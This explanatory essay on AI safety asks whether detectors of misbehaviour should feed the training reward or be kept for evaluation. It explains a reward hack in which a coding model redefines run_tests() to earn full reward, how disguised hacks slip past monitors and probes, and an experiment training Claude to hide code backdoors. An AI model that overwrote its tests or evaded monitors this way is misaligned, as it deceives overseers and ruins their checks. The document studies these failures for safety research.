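# Corrective signals inside the training objective versus evaluation after the fact

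## Where a correction can act in training

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored high. The score only approximates what the developers want, and models often find unintended ways to earn a high one. Developers who can detect such behaviour, even imperfectly, can either build that detection into the score, so that training directly discourages the behaviour, or keep it out of training and use it to evaluate the finished model.

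The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) describes a tradeoff between training on a signal for good behaviour and keeping it for evaluation. Training on the signal can produce good behaviour, but it also partly selects for misbehaviour that the signal fails to catch, and the signal is far more useful as a test if the model never trained on it. A less common arrangement trains the correction under its own objective, separate from the reward it corrects. Much of the disagreement depends on where in training a signal acts, and the usual labels, "in training" and "after the fact", each cover several different arrangements.

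### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible action. For a language model, each action is a token, which is a word or piece of a word. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt by the policy, from the prompt to the last action. The task reward is the score for completing the task, before any correction.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a mathematics model, describes a version of the loop called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same question (64 in that paper) and each attempt gets a reward r. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

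advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of tokens in trajectories with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The updated policy then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats, typically hundreds of times. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. It also means that a mediocre attempt gets reinforced if the attempts it is compared with are worse.

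In mathematics and programming, a program can often compute the reward by checking the answer. For open-ended tasks, developers commonly train a reward model to predict human or expert judgements, then use it to score answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard method, which fits the reward model to pairs of answers that people have compared. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. If one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

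Many training objectives also contain a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the model before reinforcement learning. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two ways of opening an answer and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence, the standard measure of that distance, is then about 0.37, and at the weight of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath* the penalty is about 0.015. The penalty discourages all drift, good or bad, so it does not target any particular behaviour. Lambert notes that many recent set-ups for training reasoning models switch it off.

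Outcome supervision scores only the final result of a trajectory. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that under GRPO, this gives every step the same advantage, whether the step is faulty or sound. Process supervision scores each step, usually with a process reward model (PRM). If a four-step solution has an error in its third step but still reaches the right answer, outcome supervision gives the whole solution a 1, while a PRM might score the steps 1, 1, 0 and 1.

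Under process supervision in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. If four steps had normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5, their tokens would get advantages of 0, −0.5, −1.0 and +0.5. The error in the third step therefore also lowers the advantages of the two steps before it, while the last step's advantage stays positive.

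### A model that overwrites its own tests

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) set up an unusually clear case. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, writes Python solutions to programming problems. It gets 3.0 points if its code passes all the tests and another 0.5 if the code compiles. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the code. If the model's answer defines a function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one and the real tests never run. Even if the new function does nothing but return, the answer earns the full 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution.

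Wang and colleagues classify test rewriting as environment-level exploitation, in which the policy alters what anyone would use to check its work. They also define a proxy gap, which is the true value of an output minus the score it received. If the true value is the score the genuine tests would have given, the gap is 0 for a correct solution and 0.5 − 3.5 = −3 for wrong code with an overwritten test. Over-optimisation is a wider phenomenon, in which a proxy score is pushed so far that the quality it stood for stops rising or falls.

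In a group of four attempts at one problem, say one solution is correct, two are wrong, and the last is wrong but overwrites the test. The rewards are 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The correct solution and the overwritten test both get an advantage of +1, and the other two attempts get −1. The advantage therefore doesn't distinguish the hack from the correct solution. On a hard problem, where correct solutions are rare, the hack may be the only attempt in the group that gets the higher reward.

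### Detectors and their errors

A corrective signal is a score, flag or label that developers use to reduce behaviour the task reward permits or encourages. For test overwriting, the signal comes from a detector, which many papers call a monitor. The detector may be a second language model that judges the output, or a probe, which is a small classifier that runs on the policy's internal activations.

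Three rates describe how well a detector works. Suppose 20 of 100 trajectories are hacks, and a detector flags 15 of them and 4 of the 80 honest ones. Its recall, the share of hacks it catches, is 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest trajectories it flags, is 5%. Its accuracy, the share of all trajectories it classifies correctly, is (15 + 76) / 100 = 91%. A detector that never flagged anything would still have an accuracy of 80%, with a recall of zero.

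The rates also depend on where developers set the threshold for a flag. Wong and colleagues measured one probe for the coding task at several settings:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13% | 0.8% | 67% |
| 0.48 | 51% | 9.6% | 76% |
| 0.29 | 88% | 39.7% | 70% |

The middle threshold was chosen to give a false-positive rate of 5% on the probe's validation data, which contained other kinds of deception. On coding problems the rate was nearly twice as high. A separate problem arises early in training, when hacks are still rare. If 10 trajectories in 1,000 are hacks, a detector with 75% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches seven or eight of them but also flags about fifty honest solutions.

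### The places

Developers can attach a detector's verdict to individual steps. In the coding example, a step score could penalize only the lines that redefine run_tests(). *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which deals with rewards for coding agents, uses a token-level penalty to reduce the reward for the shortcut when a trajectory matches a high-risk pattern.

A penalty on the finished trajectory is simpler. By default, Wong and colleagues subtract 3.0 points, the reward for passing the tests, from a flagged trajectory. A flagged overwrite then earns only the 0.5 points for code that compiles, instead of 3.5. They also try a penalty proportional to the detector's score, which slightly lowers the reward for nearly every trajectory.

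Screening drops flagged trajectories from the training update without penalising them. Wong and colleagues' implementation also excludes screened trajectories from the group average, and the tokens in those trajectories affect the update only through the KL penalty.

After training, a detector can still select among outputs through best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. If 3 of 16 candidate programs overwrite the tests and the detector scores those low, the user gets one of the other 13. Selection doesn't change the policy, so the policy is just as likely to overwrite the tests next time. How strongly selection can optimize the score is a separate mathematical question.

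A verdict may instead apply to the whole trained model, which developers then release or reject. A detector whose verdicts never affect a training update is a held-out evaluator. When Wong and colleagues evaluate their trained models, they change the evaluation function's name to one from a pool of eleven alternatives, to tell whether a model has merely learned to write run_tests() everywhere.

Lastly, the finding may go only to the people who maintain the environment. They could load the genuine tests after the model's code, so that a definition in the answer no longer has any effect. *The Verification Horizon* lists similar loopholes in software tasks, such as version histories that still contain the original fix, and its results suggest that closing them reduces the reward advantage of several known shortcuts. Such repairs change what later policies learn by improving the task reward,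 without adding a detector to it.

| Place | Object of the judgement | When | Does the verdict change the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | Each step of a trajectory | Before the update | Yes, through the reward |
| Trajectory penalty | One finished trajectory | After the attempt, before the update | Yes, through the reward |
| Screening | One finished trajectory | After the attempt, before the update | Yes, by removing trajectories from the update |
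| Best-of-n | Several finished outputs | When the model is in use | No |
| Accepting or rejecting the model | The trained model's behaviour on test tasks | After training | No |
| Report to developers | Trajectories or a trained model | At any time | Not directly; a repair changes the reward in later training |

### What "post-hoc" leaves open

A trajectory penalty is post-hoc, since the detector runs after the attempt has ended. The task reward is post-hoc too, because tests cannot run until the code is written. Even in *DeepSeekMath*, the PRM scores individual steps only after the policy has finished its whole group of outputs. The distinction between step and outcome scores is about what a score covers and has little to do with when it is computed.

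A score is an in-loop term if it is part of the objective the policy is trained to increase, however late the score arrives. Post-hoc evaluation, in the strict sense, is a judgement of a finished trajectory or trained model that is not used in the policy's reward.

Wang and colleagues sort detection methods by stage: monitoring during training, safeguards when the model is in use, and auditing afterwards. This is a sensible way to organise a survey, but the stage doesn't determine whether a detector's output is used for training or evaluation. For example, a team might read last week's coding trajectories and mark every overwritten test. The marks are evaluation if they go into a report, but they become training signal if an engineer subtracts them from the rewards before the next update. A detector can also run throughout a 400-step training run just to chart how often the policy overwrites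 its tests, without its output affecting the weights.

### Screening trains the policy too

Screening fits neither description well. It adds nothing to the reward, so it is not an in-loop term, yet it decides which trajectories the policy learns from. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* counts a proposal of this sort, in which a language model reviews each trajectory and decides whether to keep it, as putting the signal into training. The group of four attempts bears this out. Assume the detector flags the overwritten test and nothing else:

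| Attempt | Advantage, no correction | Advantage, penalty of 3.0 | Advantage, screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Each of the two wrong solutions | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Wrong solution, test overwritten | +1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |

Screening raises the correct solution's advantage from 1.00 to 1.41, although its reward is still 3.5, because the hack no longer raises the average. Screening pushes the hack neither up nor down, whereas the penalty would have pushed it down.

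Selection alone can train a model. *DeepSeekMath* includes online rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the policy produces answers, a filter keeps the correct ones, and the policy trains on them with equal weight. Wrong answers incur no penalty. Each round samples from the updated policy, so it builds on the results of the previous round. The method clearly outperformed a version that filtered answers from the initial model only, and the gap appeared late in training, once the policy had moved away from its starting point.

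The same compounding applies to whatever a detector misses. Suppose 98% of a policy's attempts are honest and one in five of those succeeds. Another 1% overwrite the tests openly, and 1% overwrite them in a disguised way that the detector never flags. Both kinds of overwrite always pass. Each round, screening removes the open overwrites, and the policy then learns to match the mix of passing attempts that remain. The odds of a disguised overwrite against an honest attempt grow fivefold each round, so the disguised share rises from 1% to about 5%, then 20%, then 56%. Real updates are gentler, but they move the policy in the same direction, because hacking still earns the reward in whichever form the screen misses.

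Perfect labels do not entirely remove the problem. Wong and colleagues count an answer as a hack only if it passes its own tests and fails the genuine ones. A program that solves the task but also overwrites the tests does not count, so it passes the screen with a positive advantage. Training therefore reinforces the overwriting along with the correct code. In some of their runs, full reward hacking later appeared even though the screen had removed every instance of it from the updates.

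## The case for keeping the correction out of training

A disguised overwrite keeps its full reward if it gets past a screen or a penalty. Some researchers conclude that detectors of bad behaviour shouldn't feed into training at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Either change lowers the detector's score, which is the only thing about those thoughts that affects the update.

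Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the argument into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). An AI produces an output X by a method M, and developers use a technique T to analyse M. His rule is to train only on X, never on M or T. For a coding model, X is the program, M includes the reasoning that led to it, and T might be a second model that searches the reasoning for plans to overwrite the tests. Developers use T to learn that the model is misbehaving, and he argues that if they train on it, they lose the ability to detect the misbehaviour they most need to know about.

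John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to training on ratings of X as well, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that a reward model expects people to like. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* as arguing that such training fixes some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. The remaining problems are the ones people can't easily see, which makes it hard to improve the model by trial and error. If Wentworth is right, Mowshowitz's rule needs another reason for treating outputs differently from reasoning.

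### Keeping a detector in reserve

In a comment on Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Bronson Schoen argued that it is essential to have a held-out detector. Nanda had pointed out that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and he saw no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for a model's internals. Schoen replied that developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought that produced it, and then the internal activations behind that. If they train directly on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, the obvious possibility is that the internals now hide it, and there is nothing further back to check.

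On this account, no layer of the model is off limits as long as there is still a good detector that training hasn't touched and whose errors differ from those of the detectors used in training. A team with two good detectors that make different errors could train on one of them without breaking Schoen's rule.

Nanda answered that "held out detector" covers many things. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of activations, might stop working while non-linear ones still work, and a probe for one concept might fail while probes for other concepts survive. He also doubts that there is much to protect so far. He knows of no lie detector that he trusts, and he regards the use of interpretability in Anthropic's published safety reports as experimental. This is a fair objection to banning research on the subject, but it is less reassuring about using the technique on a frontier model, because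 losing a trustworthy detector matters more when developers have few of them.

Schoen also thinks that AI companies assume a useful technique doesn't teach models to hide misbehaviour until someone shows that it does, and that the burden of proof should instead fall on whoever wants to use the technique. Nanda expects that outside researchers could easily run the necessary experiments. But experiments on other models may not settle what happened in a particular company's training run, and by training against its most obvious detector, the company may have made that detector unreliable for checking. Keeping a detector out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it will still work after training, either. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* calls held-out status "easier claimed than guaranteed".

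### Rejecting a model and penalising it

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) uses a small example to argue that rejecting models that fail a test differs in kind from training models against it. This counters the natural objection that developers who reject every failing model are also optimising for the test, only more slowly.

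Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that does what they intend. Most of the ideas are bad, and a training run based on a randomly chosen idea produces an aligned model only 10% of the time. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get round, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails could produce a misaligned model that passes.

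The developers could train a model, test it at the end, and start again with another random idea if it fails. Out of 1,000 such runs, 100 would produce aligned models, of which 90 would pass. The other 900 would produce misaligned models, of which 90 would also pass. By Bayes' rule, a model that passes has a 90/180, or 50%, chance of being aligned.

If they instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, Bayes' rule no longer gives 50%, because they aren't drawing at random from the models that pass. A run that was heading for a detectably misaligned model needs only a small change to its weights to avoid the penalty, and that change can leave the model misaligned. In the worst case, the penalty changes every failing model just enough to pass, so all the models pass but still only 10% are aligned.

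| Outcome | Accept the first model | Reject until one passes | Penalty, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Misaligned and fails the test | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Misaligned but passes | 9% | 50% | 90% |

MacDermott draws an analogy with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first to manage it does speak French. Bob advertises the prize and the phrase on a poster, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation and collects the money. Both use the same question, but Bob's candidates know it in advance and have a reason to prepare.

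The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% doesn't, as MacDermott acknowledges. Nobody can be sure how a penalty changes the path that training takes through possible weights. To match the 50%, the penalty would have to make about half of the detectably misaligned runs aligned (40 percentage points out of 81). That might happen if learning not to fail the test also taught the model something more general, but the example shows why developers can't assume it will.

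It also shows that the penalty can make the test less informative. Before the penalty, an aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so a pass is strong evidence of alignment. In the worst case, every model passes after the penalty, and developers learn nothing from the result.

Rejection has its own drawback, as the last row of the table shows. A developer who accepts the first model has a 9% chance of holding one that is misaligned but passes the test. If the developer instead rejects models until one passes, that chance rises to 50%, because the only misaligned models left are those the test misses. The accepted model is far more likely to be aligned than a random one, but the developer no longer gets the warning that the test would have given in 81% of cases.

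MacDermott grants that validation is less pure than this in practice. Teams use the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next one, and they usually seek the highest score rather than stopping at the first attempt that passes. They can therefore overfit to a validation test, though in his experience of machine learning this is a much smaller problem than overfitting to a training objective.

Rejection works in the example because 90% of misaligned models fail the test when nobody has trained them to pass it. But a very capable model might recognise the test and work out how to pass without that training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that a very smart model would probably get round a test that a small change in its weights would defeat. It suggests rejecting models earlier in training, while they are too weak to fake the answer.

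### Rare successes and shared failures

The 10% success rate may be optimistic. MacDermott considers a case where only 1% of runs produce an aligned model and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. The odds of 1 to 99 then become 2 to 99, so a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. He accepts that this would look bleak. But he claims that developers who detect misalignment have an option besides halting AI development or training against the detector, and this claim doesn't require that option to be sufficient.

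Several independent detectors can substitute for one good one, as MacDermott notes, but this takes many training runs. If 1% of runs produce an aligned model, and each detector passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, a model must pass seven detectors before it is more likely aligned than not (about 56%). Developers would need about 118 runs for each model that passed all seven. The detectors' errors would also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve when all seven test for the same thing.

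The example also assumes that each training idea succeeds or fails independently of the others. A commenter on MacDermott's post expected the outcomes to be correlated, because alignment may be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep trying ideas until a model passes will always end up with one that passes, but it will be aligned only 10% of the time. Rejecting models then doesn't improve the odds of alignment, and the result is no better than the worst case for the penalty.

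Each verdict still carries information, however. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, because the failure was evidence that none of the ideas work. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. Developers who retry until a model passes, without counting the failures, therefore can't tell when to stop trusting a pass.

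MacDermott agreed that his method matters only where some ideas work and others don't. He doubted that every idea would work even if alignment turned out to be easy, so testing would still help in that case. Reality presumably lies between full independence and the extreme case, but nobody knows where.

### What discarded runs cost

In the original example, 18% of models pass, so the developers need about 5.6 runs on average to get one that passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* uses a hypothetical cost of $10 billion per run. The average total is then about $56 billion, including $46 billion for models that nobody uses.

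Few organisations would keep paying. A developer who can afford three runs has a 55% chance of seeing all three fail, even if the ideas are independent. The choice is then between releasing nothing and releasing a model with about a 1% chance of being aligned. Someone with a budget for a single run may care most about whether that run yields an aligned model, and much less about whether the test stays informative. The reply to MacDermott makes the general point with the odds form of Bayes' rule:

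odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the test can reduce the last factor from 9 to 1, but it may also raise the odds before the test. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to above 50%, it would do better than rejection in MacDermott's example and need only one run. Proximity in weight-space doesn't rule this out, because the result depends on where the whole course of training leads.

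Developers can also save money by restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, instead of repeating the full run. But the new attempt starts with whatever the model had already learned. If the misalignment arose before the checkpoint, the retries will tend to fail together. The 50% depends on the attempts being independent, so rejection then loses much of its advantage.

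### When training makes hidden scheming more likely

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* expresses the dispute as an inequality. A scheming model pursues aims its developers don't share and hides that it is doing so. The essay considers three kinds of model that training might produce: an aligned model, with probability A; a schemer the detector can catch, with probability W; and a schemer it can't catch, with probability S, so that A + W + S = 1.

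Training against the detector removes the W group. If training favours neither aligned models (A) nor undetectable schemers (S), their probabilities grow in proportion, and the new probability of an undetectable schemer is S / (A + S). For example, if A = 0.6, W = 0.3 and S = 0.1, the probability of an undetectable schemer rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143, and the probability of an aligned model rises from 0.6 to about 0.857.

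The hope is that training generalises, so that a model which learns not to scheme detectably becomes less inclined to scheme at all. The essay represents this by a coefficient R, the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of A to S. With R included, the new probability of an undetectable schemer is

S′ = S / (S + R × A)

This is no greater than S only if the denominator is at least 1. Since 1 equals A + W + S, the condition becomes R × A ≥ A + W, or

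R ≥ 1 + W/A

For the numbers above, the threshold is 1.5. If training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by exactly 1.5, S stays at 0.1. If it multiplies the ratio by 3, S falls to about 0.053. Improving the ratio slightly isn't enough to lower S, because the runs that would have ended in detectable scheming now have to end somewhere else.

In the essay's example, developers check several versions of a model and find detectable scheming in about 60% of them. They assume that fewer than 10% are undetectable schemers, which leaves at least 30% aligned and gives a threshold of up to 3. The author would not train in that position, having little evidence that training generalises so well. This implies, somewhat oddly, that the larger the share of possible models in which developers detect scheming, the more cautious they should be about training on what they find.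 A thousand flagged trajectories from one model are little evidence about W, whereas flags on six models out of ten suggest that W is large.

In MacDermott's example, which fits the same framework, A is 0.10, W is 0.81 and S is 0.09, so the threshold is 9.1. The worst-case penalty leaves A at 0.10 and raises S to 0.90, which makes R only 0.1. Discarding failed models and trying again leaves the ratio roughly unchanged. A commenter on the essay observed that restarting whenever the detector fires reproduces the neutral case, provided the attempts are independent. Discarding therefore also raises S, from 0.1 to 0.143 in the earlier numbers. Discarding has the advantage that developers know roughly what R is, while a penalty could put R well above or below 1.

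The harm from the rise in S depends on what developers would have done with the detectable schemers. In the neutral case, the total probability of a misaligned model falls from 0.4 to 0.143, even though the undetectable part grows. On those numbers, the exchange is worth making if a detectable schemer would do more than about a seventh as much harm as an undetectable one. Developers who would catch and withdraw any detectable schemer would gain little from it. The essay allows for training below the threshold when developers are about to hand over so much control that even a detectable schemer would be catastrophic.

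The framework's weak point is that nobody can measure R or S with a detector that by definition misses the S group. The author suggests building many detectors whose errors are unrelated, training against some and measuring with the rest. One commenter doubted that enough such detectors exist, and recommended keeping detectors as far from training as possible. Another thought this impractical for frequent, minor misbehaviour, where developers gain little from watching the same failure repeatedly. The author concedes that the framework still requires a gut judgement, though about how well training will generalise rather than whether to train. Still, the framework shows that a fall in detected scheming can't settle the matter, since W falls whatever R is.

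### Acting on a finding without training on it

The simplest response to a bad result is not to deploy the model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is generally open to training on detectors, but it argues that developers who catch a model scheming should probably respond this way. They can still run improved detectors over old records to look for attempts they missed, and show the example to colleagues or governments who doubt that the risk is real.

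Stopping doesn't provide a safe model, though. Yudkowsky argues that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't. If one company refuses to run such a system and a competitor builds another two years later, the detector has only delayed the outcome. His objection applies to any plan that ends with discovering that a system is dangerous.

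Starting again is more useful when developers treat the failed run as evidence about their methods. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends using a good test and spare runs to identify bad training ideas and drop them, and argues that this is strictly better than drawing from the same list again. If six runs with one method fail and three out of four with another pass, the next run should use the second method. This puts some pressure on the test, since developers will come to favour whatever passes it. But a few such choices carry much less information about the test's weaknesses than thousands of weight updates driven by its score.

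When a flaw in a training task allows reward hacking, developers can fix the task. During the run, they track how often a detector flags reward hacking, without letting the flags affect the reward. When the rate rises, they pause training and check which tasks were in use at the time, looking most closely at those the model had failed before and now passes. They read the model's attempts to work out how the hack operates. Then they fix every task with that flaw, return to a checkpoint from before the hacking began, and resume training.

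The coding example from Wong and colleagues shows why keeping the correction out of training creates less pressure to hide misbehavior. Under their penalty, a disguise that fools the detector gains the policy 3 points, and training will tend to produce one. If the genuine tests are loaded after the model's code, the policy gains nothing by overwriting the tests or concealing that it did, so a detector can keep measuring overwriting.

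*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* leaves such repairs out of its calculation, but says in a footnote that changing the training process would ideally come first. These repairs depend on finding a specific fault. A hack that no detector flags keeps earning reward after every other loophole is closed, and a model may have learned to scheme from many tasks, none of which is faulty by itself.

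## The case for putting the correction in the training objective

Repairing a faulty task doesn't help with behaviour that developers can't trace to a particular fault. They may recognise good behaviour but be unable to state a rule for it, so they train on an approximate judgement of it. Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that all training works this way. Tests stand in for correct code, and a reward model stands in for the preferences of raters, who stand in for users. If every signal is a proxy, developers have to choose which proxies to use, and they shouldn't exclude a detector just because it is imperfect.

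Nanda thinks internal activations could provide some proxies that outputs can't. Developers may want to know whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. The model can give the same answer in either case, so scoring the answer wouldn't distinguish them, but a probe of its activations might.

One commenter on his essay observed that a reward model with a linear final layer is much like a probe, and that training on such models hasn't obviously harmed interpretability. But a reward model usually has its own weights, so the policy can change only the text the reward model reads. When a probe reads the policy's own activations, training can also change what the probe measures.

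Nanda's argument works against people who accept one proxy and reject another without evidence, but not against Wentworth, who rejects training on outputs too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that he would prefer to understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write the desired goal into it directly. The essay treats this as intractable, and adds that if models keep learning after release, changes to their weights may break whatever developers have written in.

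The essay's positive evidence is that training on proxies seems to have worked fairly well so far. Besides training models on human preferences, developers use constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced to train a model on written principles. In the original version, a model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticises each answer against a randomly drawn principle, and revises it. Developers train the model on the revisions, then use reinforcement learning with a reward model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward model is trained on harmlessness judgements from another language model and helpfulness labels from people.

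The essay describes the resulting models as helpful, honest and harmless in most contexts, with exceptions such as overselling incomplete work and cheating on long coding tasks. This is decent evidence that proxies can improve visible behaviour, but weaker evidence about hidden behaviour, which these proxies don't score. The judges in such training usually don't see the chain of thought, so the precedent supports training on outputs more than on reasoning.

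### Detectors with different weaknesses

The essay recommends training against several strong detectors, chosen so that an easy way past one is easy for another to catch. If two detectors each miss 20% of overwritten tests and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both. But that figure describes the policy before training. If one disguise works on both detectors, training can make it more common, so the proposal depends on how hard that disguise is for training to find.

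Nanda gives a reason to think that defeating the detector might be hard. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, generally finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If a model can earn reward only by defeating the detector, the detector has to be very robust. If the model can also earn reward honestly, defeating the detector only has to be harder to learn than the honest solution. A penalty for overwriting tests should therefore work better on problems the model can nearly solve than on much harder ones, where a disguised overwrite may be the only way to score.

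The essay cites an Anthropic experiment, *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert backdoors into code without triggering a detector. When the detector saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors. When the detector also saw the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the backdoor was harmless. Reasoning no longer helped the model succeed when it was trained against both detectors. The experiment rewarded backdoors, so the pressure to evade detection was stronger than in ordinary training, but it tested only one model on one kind of sabotage. Other experiments with detector penalties have produced both honesty and evasion.

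If developers train on every detector they have, they can't tell which of the two outcomes they got. When a commenter raised this, the author replied that parents don't often avoid teaching children how to behave in some situations just to keep those situations as tests, but conceded that the analogy is imperfect. The analogy fits frequent, visible failures such as sloppy code better than it fits scheming, and the author is keener to train against those failures than against scheming.

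### What a penalty adds to each update

An evaluation might show that a finished coding model overwrites its tests on 15% of problems. The developers then know that something went wrong, but not which updates caused it or how to change the weights. A penalty applied during the run gives each update a direction, making correct solutions more likely and flagged overwrites less likely, as in the earlier group of four attempts. A run with 400 updates and 256 attempts per update produces 102,400 scores, one for each attempt, while a decision to accept or reject the finished model produces only one.

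A penalty can also assign credit to particular choices. Suppose two attempts contain the same wrong code, but one also overwrites the tests. If the detector flags the overwrite, the extra lines gain no reward. The update still treats every token in an attempt alike, but over many groups of attempts, tokens that consistently accompany a penalty become less likely. Step-level rewards aim to assign credit to individual steps.

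If the penalty produces the intended behaviour, developers can also keep the run and avoid the cost of discarded runs like those in MacDermott's example.

The same information can help the policy evade the detector. Nanda distinguishes between adding a probe's score to the reward and differentiating through the probe, which means calculating how each internal activation should change to lower the score. Differentiating through the probe gives training strong guidance on how to break it. When the score is only part of the reward, training has to find an evasion by trying different behaviour. Nanda doesn't know how much harder this makes evasion, and one commenter expected evasions found this way to work against more probes.

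Each component added to a reward also gives the policy a new surface to exploit, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests using a detector less directly. A language model would flag misbehaviour and describe the fault at several levels of generality, and developers would turn the description into a principle and teach it through constitutional training. The author expects this to produce less hidden misbehaviour than penalising each flagged example, because the principle can also cover versions that are harder to catch.

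### A fixed penalty and a moving one

The simplest in-loop correction subtracts a cost from the task reward:

total reward = r − λc

Here r is the task reward, c is the cost that a detector or cost model assigns, and λ (lambda) sets how much the cost matters. In the coding example, c is 1 for a flagged trajectory and 0 otherwise, and λ is 3.0.

Choosing λ can be difficult. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a chat model with separate scores for helpfulness and harmfulness, and tried seven fixed values of λ from 0.01 to 100. Values of 5 or more made the model less harmful but also less helpful, and values of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as a method that adjusts λ during training.

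That method starts from a constraint:

maximise average r, subject to average c ≤ d

The limit d is the highest average cost the developers will accept. A Lagrangian combines the goal and the limit into one expression:

average r − λ × (average c − d)

The policy trains to increase this expression while a separate rule adjusts λ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard rule, which moves λ in the direction of the violation and never lets it fall below zero. With a step size α, it is

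new λ = max(0, λ + α × (average c − d))

Suppose the developers of the coding model set d = 0.05, so that at most 5% of trajectories may be flagged, and α = 10. Training starts with λ = 2.0, so a flagged overwrite earns 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5, still more than the 0.5 for honest but wrong code.

| Update | Share flagged | Calculation | New λ | Reward for a flagged overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.0 + 10 × (0.25 − 0.05) | 4.0 | −0.5 |
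| 2 | 2% | 4.0 + 10 × (0.02 − 0.05) | 3.7 | −0.2 |

After the first update, overwriting no longer increases net reward. The share of flagged trajectories falls below the limit, and λ starts to fall. If λ drops below 3.0, overwriting increases net reward again, so the share rises, and then λ does too. The limit therefore works partly as an allowance, because the method relaxes the penalty whenever the share is below it. Setting d to zero removes the allowance, but then λ can never fall, and every false flag raises it.

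Detector errors cause trouble even with a limit above zero. Wong and colleagues' probe flagged 9.6% of honest solutions at its middle threshold. With a 5% limit, λ would keep rising even if the policy never overwrote a test, and the policy would learn to avoid honest code that the probe flags. If the policy instead replaced open overwrites with disguised ones that the probe misses, the flag rate and λ would both fall, because the constraint limits flags rather than hacks.

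Dai and colleagues used the moving weight, λ, to train Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, over three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful. The fall can't be credited to λ alone, because each round used newly collected judgements and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

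Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used similar constraints against over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, scoring each reply on its wording and, separately, on whether it had the right intent. As training raised either score, a separate evaluation improved at first and then got worse. The researchers used the scores at these turning points as targets and trained the model to reach them while otherwise staying close to the original model.

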